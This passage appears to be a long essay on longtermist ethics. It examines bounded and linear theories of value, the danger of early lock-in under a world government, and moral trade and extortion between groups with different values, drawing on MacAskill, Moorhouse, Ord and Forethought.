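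A bounded view, on which total value approaches a ceiling as resources grow, would justify treating the utopia as near-best. One version adds up everyone's wellbeing and converts the total into value with a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. If the curve is the hyperbolic tangent, which never exceeds 1, a total wellbeing of 1.5 units gives a value of about 0.91, and doubling the wellbeing to 3 units raises the value only to about 0.995.

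This changes the bioweapons case if the 5% loss is a loss of wellbeing. A civilisation with 3 units of wellbeing would fall to 2.85, which would reduce its value by less than 0.2%. Removing a 1% extinction risk would be worth that loss.

Bounded views also avoid fanaticism, the willingness to give up a great deal for a tiny chance of something enormously valuable. On a linear view, where twice the resources, used well, yield twice the value, a common-sense utopia around one star is worth almost nothing compared with a flourishing universe. Even a 0.001% chance of the flourishing universe, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of the utopia.

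But the ceiling on value has to be low enough that few surviving futures fall well short of it. It also has to be high enough that the present world is not already near it, because otherwise the long-term future would have little to add.

Another difficulty is that the bounded view would behave like a linear one if its formula counts all the wellbeing in the universe and other civilisations contain most of it. Humanity could then change the total only slightly. A very short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so halving humanity's contribution would roughly halve the difference we make. Counting all wellbeing would also make our choices depend on how happy ancient Egyptians were or distant aliens are, which seems irrelevant.

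A bounded view can avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that such a view can rank one option above another even when the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of overall goodness, which is a strange result for a theory about making the world good.

The most damaging objection is that there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia" in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose someone must either accept this future or take a gamble that leads to a painless end to civilisation or an infernotopia ten times as large. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the larger infernotopia is below 10%. This reasoning seems much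 more reasonable than treating the larger infernotopia as hardly worse.

If goodness has a ceiling and badness has no floor, bad futures can vary enormously in value and will not cluster near zero. Survival may also be bad in expectation. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If a utopia around one star nearly reaches the ceiling, the worst feasible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. A greater than one in 10^22 chance of that worst future would outweigh every good outcome. A person with this view should favour extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

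A future could contain enormous numbers of miserable lives even if people who found life unbearable would choose to end it, because they might not be free to do so. Animals cannot make that choice, and the owners of digital minds might not allow it. A regime might also create suffering deliberately, as a threat or a punishment. Anyone who dismissed the worst future because people would end such lives would have to put its chance below one in 10^22, and nobody could be that confident in a claim about human behaviour.

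How a bounded view combines goods and bads also matters. It might put all the goods on one curve and all the bads on another, then add the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that goods and bads count equally and that one star system of utopia gets halfway to the ceiling. One star system of equally intense bads then removes half of the achievable value, even if flourishing people fill the other 10^22 systems. Under these assumptions, a future would have to be almost free of suffering to be mostly great.

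Great futures are easier to reach on a bounded view that subtracts bads from goods before applying the curve that caps value, but this view has an odd implication of its own. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled several million galaxies of happiness, adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a small and rather implausible set of bounded views makes great futures easy to reach.

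### Whether the best uses of resources dwarf the rest

Even without convergence or a ceiling, futures would fall into two groups if the best use of resources were vastly better than all others. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that did anything else with its resources would achieve close to nothing compared with one that filled space with valorium. They call the claim that the best use is this much better Extremity of the Best. In their precise version, the worthwhile but not near-best uses that people are likely to choose produce on average less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the near-best ones.

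Whether surviving futures differ greatly in value depends on how the best use of matter compares with the uses that future people are likely to choose. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but that isn't evidence of a large difference, because people don't arrange matter at random. General Motors reliably makes cars, even though almost every arrangement of matter fails to produce one.

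Some evidence comes from reports of very intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the bliss before his epileptic seizures as worth ten years of life. MacAskill and Assadi also cite a preliminary survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense, and many said the ratio was much higher.

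This is weak support for a factor of a thousand, which would take about ten doublings. The answers also depend on people's memories and on what they mean by "twice as intense". Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that Russell or Dostoevsky would really have chosen to die a decade earlier to have the experiences they described once more.

Research on perception suggests much smaller differences. According to the Weber-Fechner law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If making a light ten times more intense adds one step of perceived brightness, making it a hundred times more intense adds only two. The law holds roughly for light, sound and weight, and there is some indication that it holds for pleasant feelings.

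The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. Each addition of the same thing could bring rapidly less pleasure, even if some things bring far more pleasure than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding a baby may be many times better than eating ice cream.

People's preferences are some evidence against the extreme claim. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by a neutral state for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so someone who prefers the first option implicitly denies that the best possible experience is much more than a thousand times better than the best human one. Many people would prefer the ten years, but that may just be because they can't imagine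 the three days.

Human experience may also be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes, but it can't improve them by a comparable amount in that time. The selection pressure for a capacity to feel extreme pain was therefore stronger than for a capacity to feel extreme joy. Engineers designing a mind would not have this constraint, and could perhaps make its joys as intense as our worst pains.

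MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, though in Forethought's summary they say they would not bet on it. If the claim is true, lock-in is more worrying, because a comfortable and popular world government that never produced valorium would lose more than 99.9% of the achievable value and would therefore be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition would then cover many futures that hardly anyone today would call catastrophic.

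### Futures divided between groups

Any of these arguments might hold for a single society, but different groups could control different parts of the future. If groups that produce valorium own 40% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future has about 40% of the value it could have. Individuals can also divide their spending, for example by putting half towards moral ends and half towards themselves. MacAskill and Assadi regard this as one of the strongest general arguments against Dichotomy, because people today might be able to change the shares. Bargaining between the groups could raise the total above 40%, but not necessarily close to 100%.

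The argument works only if there are fairly few independent groups. Suppose a thousand groups receive equal territories, and each has an independent 30% chance of using its territory well. The share of territory used well will almost always be between 27% and 33%. Nearly all surviving futures would then have similar value, and the main question would be whether humanity survived long enough to divide the territory.

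However, the groups would not be independent if they all came from one society on Earth. A world government could teach all their founders the same mistake. If that mistake lowered each group's chance of success from 30% to 28.5%, the expected value of the future would fall by 5%, regardless of the number of groups. Dichotomy requires that no action can shift the upper level like this.

Dividing the future among groups is less of a problem for Dichotomy if value has a low upper limit, since one good group might be enough to get close to that limit. This holds only if the other groups produce little that is bad. If some of them create suffering on a large scale, the total value could fall anywhere from fairly good to terrible.

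### Uncertainty between theories

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how much better the best things are. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every future is worth either 0 or 1, and a 50% chance that futures are spread evenly between the two. The probability that the future is worth between 0.1 and 0.9 is then 40%, which is far too high for Dichotomy to hold.

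They admit that this is too simple, because some theories may imply that much more is at stake. If the best futures are vastly better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories could dominate the expected value even if they are probably false.

One version of this worry involves moral realism, the view that there are objective facts about value. Perhaps societies fail to converge only if realism is false, and perhaps nothing matters very much in that case. MacAskill and Assadi reply that realism does not guarantee convergence, because people could ignore objective moral facts, as the dictator does.

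The worry is also weak for theories on which value has a low ceiling. Comparing the stakes across theories requires a common scale. One could assume, for example, that all theories assign the same value to the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, or that they all agree on how bad it is to stub a toe. Under every method of setting the scale that MacAskill and Assadi consider, the best outcomes are at least as good if value has no ceiling as they are if it has a low one.

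Extremity of the Best is harder to dismiss, because some methods give it higher stakes. MacAskill and Assadi answer that the same reasoning leads to fanaticism. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best uses are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, a 1% chance that they are 100,000 times better, and so on, with the stakes rising a hundredfold at each step while the probability falls tenfold. The first possibility adds 100 to the expected value, the second 1,000, and the third 10,000. The sum grows without limit, so increasingly unlikely theories determine every decision. They conclude that these methods probably give extreme theories too much weight.

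This is a good reason to distrust these methods, but MacAskill and Assadi offer no better methods. They argue that division still undermines Dichotomy even if Extremity of the Best dominates, since some groups may produce valorium while others do not.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how much the choice of method matters with three equally likely theories. One has no ceiling or floor, one has both, and one has only a ceiling. They compare two options:

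| | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If every theory assigns the same value to the gap between extinction and the best future, the cautious option is much better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. Scaling the theories so that their outcomes vary equally in value makes the cautious option only slightly better. Comparing the theories in pairs, using the cases on which they seem to agree, makes the ambitious option much better. Governments offered a safe but mediocre future face a similar choice, and they could disagree about what to do even if they agreed about every probability.

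### Great futures as a narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* mainly argues that only a narrow range of likely futures achieves most of the value humanity could. Even a common-sense utopia could contain a moral catastrophe that its citizens overlook.

One of the essay's examples is the treatment of digital minds. Suppose people own digital minds as they now own software, and the minds come to far outnumber humans. Even if the minds do not suffer, their lives may be much worse than they could have been, and most of the future's value would be lost. Giving them full voting rights might also be unsafe, because their population could grow so fast that they soon controlled society. That would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. A world government could make either policy permanent without its human citizens noticing anything wrong.

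Moorhouse and MacAskill think our society is making a moral mistake by raising tens of billions of farm animals a year in misery. Past societies made comparable mistakes, such as slavery, and often did not recognise them.

They suggest that a future's value may be the product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on any one factor makes the whole future low in value. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth about 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48.

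These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also make good decisions about freedom and diversity. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth about 0.17, more than five times the average under independence. The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, although several of the mistakes that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss could produce them. It is more useful for illustrating how one error can outweigh many successes than for estimating the value of the future.

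An outcome can be rare among the possibilities and still be easy to reach if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but engineers have built many thousands of aircraft. Early lock-in is dangerous because it could stop people from pursuing a highly valuable future before they have worked out what it would look like.

The size of this danger depends on how much worse a typical future is than the best one. Suppose that if humanity survives without a world government, it has a 10% chance of reaching the best future, worth 1, and otherwise reaches a typical one. Suppose also that a world government would cut this chance to 5%. If a typical future is worth 0.9, the government lowers the expected value of survival from 0.91 to 0.905, a loss of about 0.5%, and would be worth forming if it removed a 1% extinction risk. If a typical future is worth only 0.05, the expected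 value falls from 0.145 to 0.0975, a loss of about a third, and the government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than about 33%.

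## Trade between value systems, and the threats that could undo it

Variety in value systems does not by itself raise the expected value of the future. This holds even if only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value and nobody knows which values lead there, conditions that may make a world of many value systems look safer than a world government that has settled on one. An example invented for this report shows why.

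Suppose ten groups hold equal power. One has the right values, and the other nine want things that are worthless by those values. On a linear view, where twice the resources yield twice the value, dividing the world equally among the groups guarantees 10% of the possible value. If one group drawn at random ruled everything instead, there would be a one in ten chance of achieving all the possible value and a nine in ten chance of achieving none, so the expected value would also be 10%.

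On these assumptions, replacing the ten value systems with one of them chosen at random would not reduce expected value, so a world government that did this would be justified if it removed even a tiny extinction risk. Variety alone is therefore not a sufficient argument against such a government.

### When division is better than a single ruler

Dividing resources among groups is better than giving one group control if returns diminish. If value is the square root of the share of resources that the right group controls, a tenth of the world yields about 32% of the possible value. A ruler drawn at random still yields only 10% on average, since nine times out of ten the right group gets nothing. A world government with a single value system would then reduce the future's expected value by about 68%, so it would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk larger than 68%.

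The advantage is even greater if some goods satisfy several views at once. Suppose the ten groups agree to use the world's resources in a way that gives each 60% of what it wants. The right group then gets 60% instead of 10%, and the extinction risk that would justify a single ruler rises to about 83%.

The returns to holding a larger share of the world could also increase. If the best things require enormous undivided projects, value might rise with the square of the share, so a group with a tenth of the world would get only 1% of the possible value. Giving the whole world to one of ten groups at random would then give each group ten times the expected value of an equal split, so all ten would prefer the lottery.

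The example also assumes that the right group is as likely to win power as any other. However, a struggle for supreme power may favour ruthless people. If this halves the right group's chance, a single ruler yields 5% in expectation, and division is twice as good even on a linear view. But ruthlessness might matter less if technical foresight about AI, rather than skill at intrigue, decides the winner.

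The struggle itself may also destroy resources. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that agents with different values may do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for everything. If the fight destroyed a fifth of the world's resources, a random winner would yield 8% instead of 10%.

### How moral trade works

Groups with different values can also gain by exchanging favours. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat.

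Neither would have made this sacrifice for the other's cause alone. Paul gives up a small convenience and secures several hundred dollars a year for poor people. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

People can trade even when they hold opposite views on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the campaigns are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out, so both would rather send the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

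The deal can work even if the two donors disagree somewhat about the facts. If each donor thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each values the two campaign gifts together as much as $500 for their own side. Under the deal, Oxfam would receive $2,000 instead, so they should still trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

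Both sides must prefer the trade to what would happen without it. Two people might achieve more by working together on one project, yet each might rather work alone than join the other's project. Ord suggests that they could toss a coin to choose the project, or that the person whose project they choose could donate to the other's favourite charity.

The no-trade outcome also affects which deals the ten groups should accept. On a linear view, each group achieves 10% of what it wants without trade, so it should accept any joint plan that gives it more, even one that gives it only 15%. A group that expected to conquer the others would demand far more.

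Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul avoids meat when she is not there and that he would not have given it up anyway, which even Paul may not know. Receipts, deposits that a cheat would forfeit, and the prospect of further deals can help people keep their promises, but contract law cannot show what they would have done without the deal.

Moral trade between strangers has had limited success. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters who wanted to swap votes across state lines. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in exchange for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to cancel out opposing political donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades. Ord doubts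 that the gains from moral trade could match those from ordinary trade, which made civilisation possible.

A moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who make it. It could make the world worse by the standards of outsiders, or by the correct standard if nobody holds the correct view. Ord considers this unlikely on the whole, because if there is a correct view, people's moral views probably cluster near it. His argument is less reassuring if only a narrow range of futures would be great, since people acting on a view close to the correct one could still miss most of the possible value.

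### Why trade could achieve more in the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more optimistic about trade in the distant future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they argue that if great futures are a narrow target, trade and compromise are the most likely way to reach one. Their argument requires only that people with at least about a millionth of the world's power find the right values and want to devote most of their resources to them. They do not expect most people to converge on those values.

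They compare this minority to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money.

A similar trade could divide the universe. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians could settle all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get a future almost as good as the best it could imagine. The minority could get nearly all the galaxies because the majority cares so little about those outside the Milky Way.

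This works only if neither group strongly objects to what the other does with its share. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse describes people who would be satisfied if their own part of space were as they wanted and the rest contained nothing they found morally repugnant. They would let most groups have the distant galaxies. But if they found galaxies full of identical blissful minds repugnant, the utilitarians would have to give up their plan or offer something in return for permission.

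Some of today's reasons for trade might disappear. Investors often trade because they have different expectations, and superintelligent advisers might bring those expectations closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several differences that would probably remain:

- Groups may value different natural resources. Some might need rocky planets at a habitable distance from their stars, while others might want to preserve beautiful regions of space.
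- Some groups may care especially about our own solar system, while others are indifferent to location.
- Some may want resources soon, perhaps to help people now alive, while others are willing to wait.
- Groups may have different attitudes to risk. Nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have settled a distant galaxy, so a cautious group could sell its claim to a bolder one.

Groups could also produce what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods, which satisfy several views with the same resources. Hedonists care only about bliss, and another group might care mainly about wisdom. If they split resources equally and each pursued its own ideal, each would get half of what it wanted. But a society of beings both very blissful and very wise might give both groups nearly everything they wanted. Ten views would usually be harder to combine than two, so the 60% in the ten-group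 example is optimistic unless many of the views are easy to satisfy.

Trade could help beings whom most people ignore. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, the minority who did care could pay them to do so. Advanced AI could also make such deals easier by finding them, negotiating them at little cost and enforcing contracts that neither side could break. If Paul were paid to give up meat, such a contract would keep him from secretly eating it, but it might not show whether he would have given it up anyway.

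### Why linear views may have little to exchange

The division of galaxies works because one galaxy almost satisfies the majority. Two groups with linear views would each want every galaxy, so neither would have resources it hardly valued to trade away. They could still gain from a hybrid good, but if each view's ideal is very specific, neither group is likely to get much more from it than from keeping its own resources. With equal shares, each group already gets half of what it wants, so a hybrid has to give each of them more than half. If any departure from a view's ideal arrangement of matter loses 99% of the value, no hybrid will come close to that.

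Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Claudia want different things. Annie and Bob compete for the same temples and worshippers, and both deny that anyone can worship two gods at once.

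Wealth may increase this competition, because some selfish wants are never satisfied. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it gives little reason to expect them to spend most of their wealth on others.

The right values may therefore start with a small share of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of that group.

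Only some of those altruists would have the right values, so the 10% share in the ten-group example may be too high. If the right group controlled only a millionth of the world, division without trade would achieve a millionth of the possible value on a linear view and 0.1% with the square-root curve.

### A ruler with nobody to trade with

A sole ruler has no reason to trade, because the ruler can take anything that others control. If a few people hold all the power, it is also less likely that any of them has the right values. A world government need not have either effect, since it could be a republic of many groups that trade with one another. The gains from trade disappear when the government that protects everyone from extinction also decides how everyone must use their resources.

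A ruler who was unsure what was right could imitate trade by dividing resources among several moral views, or by having hybrid goods produced. But nobody could make the ruler do this, and the ruler might never take the right view seriously enough to give it a share.

One critic replies that even a sole ruler might have distant trading partners. Two agents who can never communicate might each do something the other values, if each can work out how the other reasons and expects the other to do the same. The critic worries that competition between many powers would disrupt the philosophical progress needed to find such trades. This reply works only if trade without contact is possible and the ruler is wise enough to pursue it.

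Rival powers might keep any one of them from becoming sole ruler by agreeing to share resources before they know who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. An equal division would give each about 5,000.

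If both countries care equally about every tenfold increase in their resources, each values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, which is a hundred times the loser's one unit and a hundredth of the winner's 10,000. Both should therefore strongly prefer the agreement. They would both still accept an equal division unless one side's chance of winning exceeded about 92%, in which case that side would do better to refuse.

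Two countries with linear preferences would have no such reason to agree, because the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to each on average, slightly more than the guaranteed 5,000. The result is the same as in the ten-group puzzle, except that here the groups gain nothing from sharing.

The agreement would also be hard to enforce, because no higher authority could punish a country that broke it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could keep their growth in balance, with each able to observe the other and retaliate against small violations. This would fail if a single violation could give one side a decisive advantage. A hasty agreement could also lock in a bad division of resources.

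### How extortion differs from trade

Groups that can bargain can also threaten each other. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals, and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used for good. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In a trade, by contrast, both sides think they are better off than if they had never met.

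An offer of trade can encourage behaviour close to extortion. Ord's example is someone who thinks animals do not matter and starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. Ord expects that if such offers did more harm than good, people would stop making them.

But refusing to give in might not be enough to stop a determined extortionist. In a summary of the Forethought essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that groups could change their own motives or make binding commitments to produce what others hate. Their threats would then be fully credible. The technology that made contracts reliable could therefore also make extortion more effective.

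A few executed threats could do great damage. If goods and bads weigh equally, Forethought calculates that spending 1% of all resources on the worst possible threats lowers the value of the future by two percentage points. One point is the good those resources could have done, and the other is the harm. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same 1% makes the future worse than nothing, even if everyone uses the other 99% perfectly.

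Bad outcomes carry more weight under views that prioritize preventing suffering, or that limit how good the future can be but not how bad it can be. Intense suffering might also take fewer resources to produce than equally intense happiness.

If the ten groups spend 1% of the world's resources on harms that weigh twenty times as much as goods, those harms subtract 20 percentage points, ignoring the small amount of good the same resources could have done.

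| | No threats carried out | 1% of resources spent on threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ten groups, linear view, no trade | 10% | −10% |
| Ten groups, value is the square root of the share | 32% | 12% |
| Ten groups, goods that give each view 60% | 60% | 40% |
| One ruler drawn at random | 10% | 10% |

The ruler's figure stays the same because someone who controls everything has nobody to extort. Leaving it unchanged is somewhat generous to the ruler, who might still create suffering out of cruelty or to frighten subjects into obedience.

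With these numbers, a divided world without trade is worse than both a random ruler and extinction, so saving it from extinction would do harm in expectation. A divided world with hybrid goods is still much better than a random ruler. It would lose this advantage if the groups spent more than 2.5% of their resources carrying out threats, and above 3% it would be worse than extinction.

Even threats that nobody carries out can do damage, because they transfer resources to people willing to make them. People with the right values may be less willing than others to threaten harm. If the group with the right values held a tenth of the world and gave up half of that to extortionists, division without trade would achieve only 5% of the possible value on a linear view.

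Such threats could make the future worse even if there are objective moral facts. A reader of MacAskill's summary questioned this, suggesting that people would have to be overconfident in mistaken moral views, and that this overconfidence should fade as they became more intelligent. But an extortionist need not be mistaken about morality. Alice could know that animal suffering is terrible and still threaten to cause it to get what she wants.

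Laws against threats would help, and most legal systems already punish blackmail and threats of violence. But current laws do not cover every threat to destroy something valuable. Forethought points out that Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would distress her. This suggests that it may be hard to draw an objective legal line between threats and acceptable requests. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable.

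A strong world government might be able to enforce such a law, but it could also impose a single value system. In the hybrid-goods case, stopping all threats would raise the value of the future from 40% to 60%. If the government instead became a ruler with random values, the expected value would fall to 10%. Leaving aside any effect on extinction, the government would be worth forming only if the chance of this was below 40%.

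Nobody has good estimates of how common executed threats would be. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats may make people more likely to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not investigated the subject in depth, despite its importance.

### What trade could achieve on different moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask under which moral views trade would probably lead to a mostly great future, one that achieves most of the possible value. Their answers depend on whether value has a ceiling, how much bads count, and whether bads are subtracted from goods before the ceiling applies. They also assume that some people have the right values and are free to trade.

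| Moral view | Groups spend a small but meaningful share of resources on executed threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on net value, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling on net value, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Separate totals for goods and bads, with a ceiling on goods | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less | Likely |
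| Linear view, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is compatible with others | Unlikely unless the view is compatible with others |
| Linear view, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely unless the view is compatible with others |

Separate totals lead to such bad results because a large civilisation would probably produce enough goods to reach the ceiling and enough bads to reach any floor. If the floor is as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, the goods and bads cancel out. If there is no floor, the bads will probably outweigh the goods.

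Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires considerable sacrifice, because most of the moral views they consider are vulnerable to such threats. They also conclude that people should reserve a small share of resources for views that are easy to satisfy. On a linear view, giving up 1% of the universe loses at most about 1% of the possible value. That 1% could secure a nearly perfect future for someone who wants a utopia around a few stars. How much this gain matters depends on how one compares the stakes between moral theories.

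These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic. When he wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now estimates 5–10%. In his summary, he says he is setting aside the risk of futures with enormous amounts of suffering, which he calls "a big caveat". Executed threats could produce such futures, so an estimate that included this risk might be much lower.

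He does not say how much of the increase comes from trade. If trade alone raised the expected value of survival from 1% to 5%, a world government that ended trade would reduce that value by four fifths. The government would then be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 80%.

### Bans, votes and free riders

A minority can also lose what it values most through ordinary politics. If the nine other groups outvote the right group and ban its favourite use of resources, its tenth of the world may yield nothing. MacAskill compares this to most rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelics. Most people place little value on these drugs, but a hedonist could argue that the bans rule out some of the best experiences money can buy.

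Trading votes can protect a minority that cares intensely about a single issue. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for one policy. But this works only if the government needs the senator's vote. A majority that can always win without the minority has much less reason to bargain.

People may also vote to show loyalty to their social group rather than to choose the best outcome. Even if they vote sincerely, a procedure that gives people what they want can produce a very different result from one that combines their best guesses about what is right. For example, if nine groups want temples but suspect that the tenth is right about morality, the first procedure would lead to temples, but the second might not.

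The result of bargaining can also depend on when it happens. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if people bargained over the future now, many might be satisfied with goods that quickly meet their ordinary needs, leaving much of the universe to others. But once they were very rich, they might want every additional galaxy as much as the last. People today also don't know what they would value after long reflection, so they may be more willing to accept a fair procedure now than later. Waiting would give them time to learn but could make agreement harder.

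Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a different problem, which arises when power is divided among too many groups. If millions of independent communities all value some moral good, each may prefer to spend its resources on itself while the others provide the good. Suppose a thousand communities have one unit of resources each. Each values a unit spent on itself at 1, and a unit that anyone spends on the shared good at 0.01. If all contribute, each receives 10 units of value instead of 1. But a community that contributes on its own gives up 1 to gain 0.01, so none will contribute without an enforceable agreement.

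Governments have historically solved this problem by taxing everyone, so Forethought thinks shared moral goods are most likely to receive funding if power is widely distributed but a government can tax people for the goods they vote for. Better coordination technology might eventually make voluntary agreements work as well. But taxation helps only with goods that enough voters support, so a small minority with the right values would still need to trade for anything nobody else wanted.

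## Diversity as a protection against moral error

Real groups change their minds. If people who are free to argue and experiment tend to find better values over time, early lock-in makes the average future worse by stopping them. Groups that never changed their minds would gain nothing on average from sharing the world, unless they could trade or the returns to power diminished. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a similar objection to MacAskill's argument about lock-in, that events that narrow the range of possible futures may hardly change their average value.

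Suppose people with the right values hold 10% of the world's power today, and a few centuries of free debate would raise this to 30%. On a linear view, a government that gave one of today's groups permanent control would achieve 10% of the possible value on average, instead of 30%. Forming that government would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 67%. If debate would raise the share only to 11%, the threshold would fall to about 9%.

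The argument from moral learning assumes that present values probably contain serious errors, that people find such errors through dissent and by comparing ways of life, and that a single authority would suppress both. It therefore depends on how much a diverse society would learn.

### Mill's argument

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument that diversity of opinion protects against error in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that authorities who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong, when the opinion may be true. It may also be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own beliefs.

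Mill applied the same reasoning to conduct. He wanted people to try different "experiments of living", so that others could see how they turned out. He thought Europe had progressed because its nations and classes followed many different paths. Each would have liked to force the others onto its own path, but their attempts to do so rarely succeeded for long.

John Stuart Mill did not believe that truth always defeats persecution. By his count, the authorities crushed the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther, including when they suppressed the Cathars. The advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it, until one rediscovery comes at a time when persecution fails. If each attempt has a 5% chance of surviving, twenty attempts give a 64% chance that at least one does. A permanent world government with reliable surveillance could reduce every attempt's chance to almost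 zero.

### How wrong present values may be

In *Will MacAskill*, an interview about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks whether modern Western values are likely to be mediocre, given how easily history could have produced others. MacAskill agrees that we are probably far from the moral truth. If the Nazis had won the Second World War, he says, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He still thinks present values are better than history would usually have produced, because we could have missed out on abolition, feminism and democracy. But if the industrial revolution had begun in India, the world might have avoided large-scale factory farming.

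It is easier to accept that serious moral errors exist than to show that free societies tend to correct them. Forethought points out that values have, by definition, moved towards modern ones, and that people raised with modern values will naturally approve. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing might judge the last two centuries differently. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would have more than a billion people, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy. Judged by total wellbeing, the move to smaller families was an enormous loss, yet hardly anyone regards it as a moral question.

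### Abolition as a test case

The abolition of slavery is a well-known example of a society correcting a grave moral error. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. One of them was Benjamin Lay, a Pennsylvania Quaker who denounced slaveholders in his own community. The Quakers disowned him in 1738, but twenty years later their Philadelphia meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. Lay only had to persuade a small, self-governing sect, whose members later helped lead the wider campaign.

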